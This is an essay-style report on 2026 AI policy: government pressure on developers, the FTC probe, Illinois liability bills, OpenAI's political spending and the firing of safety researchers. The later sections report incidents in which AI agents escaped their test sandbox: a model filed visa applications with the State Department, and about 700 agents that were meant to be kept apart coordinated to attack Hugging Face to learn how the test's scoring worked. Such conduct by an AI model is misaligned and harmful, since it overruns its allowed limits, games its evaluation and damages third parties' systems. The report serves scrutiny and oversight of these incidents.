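OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. The company said it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government before the launch. At the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners.

Sam Altman announced the delay on X himself, calling it "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. He said the company was working with the government to make it generally available as fast as possible. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The government's request had delayed the wider release by at least 12 days.

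OpenAI was more open than Anthropic about having briefed the government, but "previewed" could mean that policy staff described the model in a meeting or that OpenAI's test team let government evaluators use it for weeks. OpenAI also did not say in its statement whether officials asked for the delay because of something they had learned about GPT-5.6 or because they were being cautious with every strong model after Mythos.

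Accounts also differ on the government's role in selecting the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government who was participating. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical intelligence firm Stratfor, says the government had vetted them. Vetting gives officials a say in who a company's customers are, which they don't have if the company only sends them a list of names.

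Conner argues that OpenAI must have known what had just happened to Anthropic, so the request carried an implicit threat. This is partly convincing, because the government had shown two weeks earlier that it could take a model away from its users at short notice, and a company with a launch ready would not want to risk that. But OpenAI might have agreed even without a threat, since its own framework allows it to limit a dangerous model to users it trusts.

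The companies' policy staff do not seem to have expected much of this. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry that had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and was now "reeling". Some in the industry even missed Biden-style regulation. Wei's interviewees had been concerned mainly with companies pressing governments, but in June governments were also pressing companies hard.

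### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to make it public. In mid-October, Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to see it. A company that has not seen the rules cannot know whether its next model falls under them, and outsiders cannot check whether the government applies them equally to all companies.

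Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models and have to rely on what policy staff or American officials told it. British ministers would then have no tests of their own to check briefings against.

Conner imagines the administration abusing secrecy by making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democrats. He does not allege that this has happened. He wants Congress to hold hearings, give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, and require disclosure and court review whenever they use it. Court review would probably do the most to bring out the evidence, because a judge could ask both the government and the company what tests they had run. Several senators have written to the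 administration asking for information about the framework.

Officials have reasons for some secrecy. A published list of hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them, and could show attackers which flaws the government worries about. Those reasons apply much less to the rules on which companies take part, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal.

### Visa applications by a test model

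On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models, during testing, had submitted 20 applications for temporary visas through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. A State Department official said that the department had processed none of them and that the model had not compromised its systems (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

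The next day Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents but did not name the affected systems, so officials had received more detail than the public. When officials received those details, the first application was about five months old, though Aydogan does not report when Anthropic discovered it.

Within a day, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must immediately report such incidents and remedy them. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the announcement for Axios in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called the requirement a national-security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described it as the task force's first "action".

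This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company's disclosure changing government policy. It probably helped that officials can understand a machine applying for visas without training, whereas a score on a hacking test needs explaining. The task force also described the model's use of government systems as "fraudulent". Other companies may hesitate to report incidents if doing so brings a public accusation, especially while the penalty for not reporting is unknown.

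### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

In all these exchanges, the company could largely choose who spoke for it and which documents to bring, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can take that choice away. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating both companies, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. An FTC spokesperson later confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed them, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, which said the investigation began in the summer.

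The FTC sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena for gathering evidence before a possible lawsuit, on 14 October. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to one unnamed person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations.

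It makes sense for an agency that can act against unfair or deceptive practices to request marketing materials together with safety documents. Investigators can compare an advertisement with the internal report on the same model and see whether a doubt in the report was left out of the advertisement. If they also obtain drafts and comments, they may find out who removed it, which job postings and company statements do not reveal.

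On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the company was pitching its stock-market listing to investors the same day. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

Even if the FTC compels testimony, it may not hear from the people with the evidence. An executive can explain why the company released a model but may know the tests only from someone else's summary. Investigators who want to know what a test left out would need to question the testers or read their original reports.

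The FTC is also not independent of the administration that pressed Anthropic and OpenAI in June. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force and, like other officials, has said that companies should not release unsafe AI. The inquiry could therefore serve to press the companies further as well as to gather facts. Its legal scope is narrower than the aim of preventing unsafe releases, because the FTC has to show that a safety failure harmed or deceived consumers. For example, a model that attacks another company's computers during a test may be dangerous without having misled any customer.

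The FTC generally keeps documents from such investigations confidential unless it brings a case. State lawsuits may reveal more, as New Mexico's did with Meta's emails about its chatbots. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

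## OpenAI's reversal on an Illinois liability bill and its staff's objections

In April 2026, OpenAI testified for an Illinois bill that would have protected AI developers from most lawsuits over the worst disasters their models might cause. By mid-May the company had disavowed that protection and endorsed a stricter bill. Employees complained that spring about the first bill and about a campaign fund that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had helped to finance. In June Brockman told them that he had no plans to give the fund a second $25 million. The evidence that the employees' complaints caused these changes is stronger for Brockman's decision than for the company's.

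### The letter against SB 1047

OpenAI had clashed with safety researchers over a state bill before. On 21 August 2024, it wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who had introduced SB 1047, opposing the bill (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, signed the letter and argued that only a "clear federal framework" would help the United States keep its advantage over rivals such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

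Two former employees responded within days. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely, and that its lobbying did not surprise them. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. They wrote that OpenAI had chosen to "fearmonger and offer excuses". William Saunders had been on the technical staff, but Daniel Kokotajlo signed as a former member of the policy staff, so the disagreement was not simply between technical and policy staff.

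If Wiener described the letter fairly, Kwon was mainly arguing about which government should regulate AI. A strategy chief does not need test results for that argument, so the letter is weak evidence that anyone displaced the testers. OpenAI also had other ways to apply pressure. Lapowsky writes that it reportedly paused an expansion of its San Francisco offices while it urged Governor Newsom to veto the bill. OpenAI declined to comment on its office plans.

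Chris Lehane took over global policy that same month. The company still preferred federal rules after SB 1047, and that preference helps explain what it did in Illinois.

### The liability shield in SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. The text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. Its main provision is a liability shield, a rule that prevents courts from holding a developer responsible for certain harms. The shield applies only to "critical harms", which must meet two conditions:

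- The harm kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or does at least $1 billion of damage to property.
- It comes about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through something a model does with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer is shielded from liability if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and if it published two documents. The first is a safety protocol, which the developer must have followed before releasing the model. The second is a report on the model, published at the time of release, that includes a summary of the test results. The developer may redact parts of both to protect security and trade secrets.

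Developers write their own protocols. A protocol must explain how the developer tests for critical harms, which thresholds it uses and what it may do when a model reaches one. It must also explain "whether and how" the developer will use outside assessors, so a developer could meet that requirement by stating that it will use none.

Developers also have easier routes to the shield. A developer can skip both documents for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI had already said it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, so it could probably have obtained the shield with little extra work.

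Suppose a company promises in its protocol to test each model for help with biological weapons. It runs the test with questions that are far too easy, and the model passes. Terrorists then use the model to make a pathogen that kills 150 people. The victims' families may be able to show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, but they probably cannot show recklessness, which usually means ignoring a known danger. Under SB 3444 they would then recover nothing from the developer. If the same attack had killed 40 people and done little other damage, the families could have sued under ordinary law, because the bill shields developers only when the harm is very large.

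Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the bill set the bar "very low" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). For highly dangerous activities, she said, liability typically does not depend on a company's state of mind at all. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

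The usual comparison is American law on nuclear accidents, under which operators are responsible whatever their intentions and the industry pays into shared insurance pools. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the pools paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance too, so that insurers would have a reason to estimate the risks. Weil warned against copying only half of the nuclear system. Scientists broadly know which rules prevent reactor accidents, but not yet which rules would prevent AI accidents.

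### OpenAI's testimony and Anthropic's opposition

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill. She argued that federal regulation was essential to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", and that state laws could work if they led towards a federal system. SB 3444 suited that aim because it would stop applying once the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

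A spokesperson, Jamie Radice, gave a broader reason, saying OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they focus on "reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Neither the statement nor the reported testimony explains how the shield would reduce that risk. The best available argument is that the shield rewards developers for publishing their protocols, but California already required developers above the revenue threshold to publish a framework without offering them a shield.

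Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, because the bill's protection from liability had conditions and did not cover smaller harms. Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and would create a system for reporting incidents.

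Others doubted that SB 3444 could pass. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90 per cent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As Wisor described the question, it did not mention the bill's conditions for the exemption, so opposition to the bill may have been lower. Cunningham, the bill's sponsor, told Politico in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, which was the bill's main provision.

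### Lehane and the "doomers"

While the bill was in committee, Lehane spoke to the San Francisco Standard about how people talk about AI. The week before, a man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and the authorities had found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would make humanity extinct. "Some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible," Lehane said, adding that such ideas "do have consequences" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*).

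Lehane criticised both people who expect everyone to live in beachside houses and paint watercolours while AI does the work, and "the doomers", who in his view have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He wanted AI companies to explain much better why the technology would be good for people and their families.

The attack on a colleague's home gave OpenAI's chief spokesman on policy a good reason to ask for calmer language, and some predictions about jobs had failed to come true. But he described the doomers inaccurately. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe mostly worry about what machines might do, or what a few criminals might do with them, and can think well of humanity. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework contains rules for models that could help kill thousands of people. Some of the employees who apply those rules hold views that an outsider could easily call doomerism,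 and the spokesman had now linked such views to violence.

Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher who helps lead work on OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, disagreed with Lehane in public. Brundage, Saunders and Kokotajlo had all left before they criticised the company openly, but Wolfe stayed and was still commenting on its politics in June. An employee who disagrees in public can show that not everyone at the company shares the policy department's view, but cannot change what that department tells legislators.

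### The May meeting and the endorsement of SB 315

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees had also expressed disappointment about the Illinois bill. Transformer covers AI policy, and its publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. One employee told Transformer about a "tense" meeting with Lehane in May. Staff had been raising concerns with global affairs for weeks about OpenAI's own policy actions and its links to Leading the Future, the campaign fund that Brockman supported. At the meeting, they pressed the company to clarify those links.

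The account of the meeting comes from one unnamed person, who did not say which day it took place. OpenAI changed its position on SB 3444 in the same month, so the meeting may have come before or after the change.

OpenAI changed its position in written testimony to the Illinois Senate in the week of 15 May, again from Niedermeyer. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, reprinted Transformer's report of the testimony on Capitol Fax, an Illinois political news site. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer wrote, using another term for the shield. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to "a broader, coordinated approach to frontier AI safety" and helped align state rules with emerging national standards. OpenAI had been "silent" on the shield, she wrote, and "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework".

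This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the shield was the bill's central provision. SB 3444 required developers to publish a protocol and a report only if they wanted the shield. If legislators had deleted the shield and changed nothing else, the bill would have required almost nothing. A company could hardly support the rest of the bill while taking no view on the shield.

Niedermeyer's account is more convincing on OpenAI's motive. She argued in both April and May for aligning state rules with national ones, so the company may have cared more about that than about liability. A commenter on Capitol Fax offered another innocent explanation, that sponsors often file a bill with the most favourable wording they can imagine to leave room for negotiation. OpenAI may have expected the shield to disappear, but then it could have said so when journalists asked in April.

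OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, which requires safety frameworks and annual outside audits. Transformer identified it as a later version of SB 3261, which Anthropic had backed from the start. OpenAI's support for the audits is more surprising than its support for the frameworks, because legislators had removed audits from New York's RAISE Act after the industry objected.

SB 3444 never reached a recorded vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate returned the bill on 22 May to the Assignments committee, where it had started, and took no further action. The Daily Herald reported that SB 315 passed with broad support from both parties.

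### Leading the Future

The other complaint concerned a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to help or defeat candidates. It must disclose its donors, and it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with their campaigns. A rich person who could give a candidate only a few thousand dollars directly can therefore give a super PAC millions.

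The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 to elect candidates favourable to the AI industry and resist a patchwork of state laws. Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million that year, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Lapowsky reported that the super PAC raised $125 million in 2025, while The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group hostile to it, put the total at $75 million. The Brockmans supplied a fifth of the money by Lapowsky's figure, or a third by the campaign group's.

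Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. It announced its campaign against him more than a year before the election. Bores told Lapowsky that the group announced it so early to scare other legislators. Some advertisements attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, which has a contract with the immigration authorities, although a Palantir co-founder was among the super PAC's donors. Bores said he had left Palantir because of that contract. He lost his primary.

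Lapowsky wrote that Leading the Future was set up with Lehane's input and modelled on the cryptocurrency fund he had helped to start. Transformer reported that people in AI policy believe Lehane chose Josh Vlasto, a Democratic political operative, as one of its two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked, but that is weak evidence because press offices often ignore questions about personnel.

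Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way" and was no longer involved. He told another outlet that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics" of the super PAC.

### The statement of 1 June

OpenAI addressed the matter in a public post on 1 June. Kwon gave employees a preview that day, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor report based on internal Slack messages. Kwon thus treated staff as one of the post's audiences.

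OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the company had not given money to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, that Brockman's engagement with Leading the Future (LTF) was personal, and that OpenAI did not "direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations". It also says, in bold, that no outside political group spoke for the company, and it criticises astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one.

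Researchers welcomed the post. Wolfe was happy that the company had published it and said he personally disliked "a lot of things I've heard about LTF". Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, said the post was useful because staff could now show it to people who work in Congress. Jain's remark suggests why researchers cared about a political fund. A congressional aide who thinks OpenAI is paying to defeat a safety bill's sponsor has less reason to believe an OpenAI researcher who describes a risk.

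The post does not mention Lehane's advice, and it conflicts with text messages that Transformer had. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, a nonprofit attached to Leading the Future that does not have to name its donors. On 3 May he told Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When later asked who was in charge, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat.

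Both organisations denied it. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that neither the super PAC nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. She repeated that the founders had consulted Lehane in 2025 and that he had no current role.

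Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. He also wrote that Leading the Future funds his group, so the Brockmans' money could have reached Build American AI indirectly, and OpenAI's denial would still be accurate. By his account, the funders spoke to Moffat and Vlasto and not to him, which limits what he could know about their influence. His messages show that someone senior in the operation thought of OpenAI as a funder with a say, but not that the company paid or gave instructions.

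Lehane's role is harder for OpenAI to explain, because a company spokesperson had said that OpenAI had "not provided funding or any support to" either group. While an engineer who advises a campaign at the weekend is clearly acting as a private person, advising on an organisation that will fight over AI law is very close to Lehane's job as head of global affairs. The spokesperson's claim is true only if his advice does not count as support from OpenAI.

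Days after the post, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had been running several anonymous accounts on X, the sort of tactic OpenAI had just condemned. However, the two groups' positions on legislation moved closer to OpenAI's. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after OpenAI had done so, and only once the bill had passed, when an endorsement carried no risk. Transformer noted the resemblance to OpenAI's positions. The shift could mean that OpenAI still had influence over the groups, or that they had recognized these laws were going to exist anyway.

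### Money on both sides

Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported on 17 July that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want stricter safety rules for frontier developers. Wired had first reported the donations two days earlier. The donors included researchers who study AI's risks.

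The average employee gift was about $31,000, a large sum for an individual, but the Brockmans' $25 million was more than a hundred times the employees' total. The employees' gifts had more effect as publicity than as money, because they showed voters and legislators that people inside OpenAI disagreed with its president about regulation.

By then Brockman had changed his plans, though the public did not know. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, relayed the New York Times's report of the change on 30 September. Leading the Future (LTF) had announced that Brockman and his wife would give a total of $50 million, and in February it said the second half would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. The money did not arrive in that quarter or the next. Ten days after OpenAI's June post, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF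 keeps reflecting on the company". He and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time".

He had also been trying to change the organisation. In the same message, he wrote that he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). He had told an interviewer in May that he did not agree with all of the organisation's spending. The Brockmans' representative and Leading the Future declined to comment to the Times.

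### Which pressures came first

Semafor, in its headline on Lovely's report, credited employees with forcing Brockman to back down. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company, although it has an interest in believing that pressure works.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Before OpenAI disavowed the shield in mid-May? | Before Brockman's message of 11 June? |
|---|---|---|---|
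| Brockman's second gift misses its first deadline | 31 March | Yes | Yes |
| SB 3444's sponsor doubts that the shield will survive | 14 April | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic opposes SB 3444 | April | Yes | Yes |
| Employees press Lehane at a meeting | May, day unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Employees' gifts to Guardrails Alliance become public | 15 July | No | No |
| Democratic campaign staff urge their party to refuse Leading the Future's money | September | No | No |

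Outside causes are enough to explain why OpenAI dropped its support for the liability shield in SB 3444. Bullock had called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever, and its sponsor had partly abandoned the shield within days of the first press reports, so OpenAI gave up very little by disavowing it. Staff disappointment may have sped up the decision or made the wording firmer, but no published message or named participant links it to the reversal.

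In endorsing SB 315, OpenAI accepted audits and possible fines that it could have opposed. Rivalry with Anthropic probably played some part. While the two companies backed different bills, articles about Illinois contrasted the developer that wanted protection from lawsuits with the one that did not. OpenAI ended that comparison by joining Anthropic's side. This is an inference that no OpenAI employee has confirmed. Lehane's strategy of "reverse federalism" is at least as good an explanation, because SB 315 closely followed the laws in California and New York. On that reading, the global affairs team corrected a tactical mistake and kept the same goal.

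The employees' influence is much clearer in the 1 June statement. They had asked the company to clarify its relationship with the super PAC, and it did so shortly afterwards, giving staff a preview. Brockman's message is the best evidence because he gave the reason himself, writing that Leading the Future had become "so much of a distraction for people here". But he was already more than two months late with the money, and the first deadline had passed before OpenAI's testimony on SB 3444 became news. His own doubts, or unreported complaints from staff, may have delayed the gift before the May meeting. The June message shows that staff gave him a reason not to pay, possibly the main one, but not that he would have paid otherwise.

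OpenAI continued to support stricter rules after the spring. In September, Lehane told reporters that the company was backing two bipartisan bills in Congress that would require independent audits, Yildirim reported. By then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which gave the company a strong new reason to support audits, so its support for these bills is weak evidence about the effect of the May meeting.

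The employees protested after the company had acted, winning a public clarification and perhaps sparing a safety bill's supporters another $25 million in opposition spending. Niedermeyer, of global affairs, delivered both the April testimony and the May correction. OpenAI has not said whether any of its safety researchers read either statement before it went to the Illinois Senate.

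## Safety researchers who addressed governments and auditors themselves

OpenAI's global affairs department spoke for the company in Illinois, but in the second half of 2026 researchers at several frontier developers spoke to governments and outside investigators themselves. In July more than a thousand employees petitioned the US government. Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, one of whom says the company objected to how he had communicated with an outside investigator. A former Anthropic researcher testified to New York's city council on 5 October, and in December Anthropic's chief science officer publicly disputed OpenAI's plan for limiting AI.

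### The July petition

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier developers wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. AI's abilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control them. The signers thought that society might need to buy time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

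They did not list the tools, but a government that wanted to slow AI research worldwide would need at least a way to measure its pace and a way to check that others are keeping to an agreed limit. Without that check, a company that slowed down would have to take its competitors' word that they had too.

The petition's signers wanted a pause to be possible later but did not ask for one, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The petition had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it became public, and 1,171 by 29 July. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signers, about a third, were OpenAI employees.

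Many of the signers hold senior positions at AI companies. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and Jack Clark. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. The first twenty names on the petition's website include no current head of global affairs or public policy, although Clark ran Anthropic's policy department until March.

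Stan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the petition, which makes it weak evidence that technical staff set company policy. An Anthropic engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive, which takes far less courage than confronting Chris Lehane over a campaign fund, as OpenAI employees had done in May. The request was also easy for the companies to endorse, since it didn't oblige them to slow down or publish anything.

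Staff may still have supplied the idea. Korbak and colleagues wrote that Jasmine Wang, a safety employee at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing", which the petition made popular. If so, an idea from the safety staff became the company's official position within about a year of her return to OpenAI in 2025, helped by leaders who already agreed with it.

Signing meant more at a company whose leaders did not agree. Legislators had good reason to notice Summer Yue's name among Meta's signers, because she is the company's director of alignment and risk and helps assign each model's risk level.

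Some signers wanted more than the petition asked for. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented on the website that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. His comment points to the petition's main weakness, which is that several signers could have ordered this work at their own companies immediately but asked a government to begin it instead. They could reply that a limit agreed among four American companies would not bind other companies, including Chinese ones.

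### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The petition came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In a July test of hacking ability, roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked.

METR, the third-party evaluator that had helped develop safety frameworks, argued after the disclosure that companies should keep records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. It wanted independent researchers to conduct or at least review those investigations, The Decoder reported. OpenAI let METR try this while its own investigation continued.

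Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) details the terms. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but the investigators spent six days there in all. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data, and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they reported that theirs was incomplete.

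Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the technical contact for METR. The role required someone who understood the data and could answer the investigators' questions quickly. A public-policy manager could have arranged the visits but would have struggled to explain why some transcripts were missing.

OpenAI limited what METR could investigate and publish. It set the period METR could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans for preventing another break-in. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. METR's private report had quoted the agents' written reasoning more than a hundred times. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed thirty such quotations in the public version,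 and METR had to paraphrase others.

METR took no fee and says that donations fund its work. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. Its staff also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions and said that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to them.

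METR deserves credit for the admission, but the weakness is real. An investigator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be polite, much as a policy employee does with a legislator. A law requiring companies to let investigators in after a serious incident would largely remove that reason.

Even on these terms, the public learned that the attack was much larger than people had believed. It involved roughly 700 agents, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August, so outsiders can't tell how much it would have disclosed without METR.

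### Three dismissals

About five weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. In a statement that day, OpenAI accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). By the next day there were reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

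The three answered on 8 October with a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group, and each posted a short account on X.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Studied whether people can follow models' reasoning; METR's technical contact | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still writing |
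| Jasmine Wang | Co-led the programme for safety cases | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she clicked by accident and told the executive within minutes |
| Mikita Balesni | Tested alignment; worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable | Not stated in the letter | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

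Korbak said OpenAI gave him the reason only orally. The company's head of safety told him in a meeting that they no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Korbak and colleagues also denied rumours that they had told the press about their dismissal and had told The Information about a technique in the Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. They wrote that The Information's article had undermined their own work. Other people were accusing them of sharing a memo meant for the board, but they said OpenAI had never raised that accusation with them.

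OpenAI replied the next morning that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It said it had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas", BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

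The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Korbak may have broken a rule while doing his job. Similarly, a press officer's job is to talk to reporters, but a company can still dismiss one for handing over the wrong file.

The main disagreement is over whether there was a clear rule. OpenAI says its policies were clear. The researchers wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its internal policies "in real time". OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the rule and the date it took effect, without revealing what anyone shared. It has not said publicly which policy the three broke, what information was involved or who received it. The researchers have not published the messages to METR, the permissions they say they had, or the versions of the rules they were following. They may be unable to, since the documents are probably confidential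 themselves.

The two sides largely agree on the technical questions, and nobody has pointed to a test result that OpenAI wanted hidden. The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to go ahead with its plan to bring in outside assessors. The company replied that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needs to commit to monitoring, and that it was finalising contracts with assessors.

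No one has said publicly that policy staff made the decision or took part in it. Korbak heard it from the head of safety, a technical role and the only one named in the affair. On the public evidence, policy staff did not displace anyone. The dismissals matter to policy work because they affect who is willing to talk to outsiders. If researchers who deal with METR fear for their jobs, they will leave more of the talking to communications staff, who know less about the tests.

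Wang said the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next, "without being told why", if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. She also said the three were not the first people the company had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that year, described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AI's risks (Fortune), and the 2026 letter used almost the same word.

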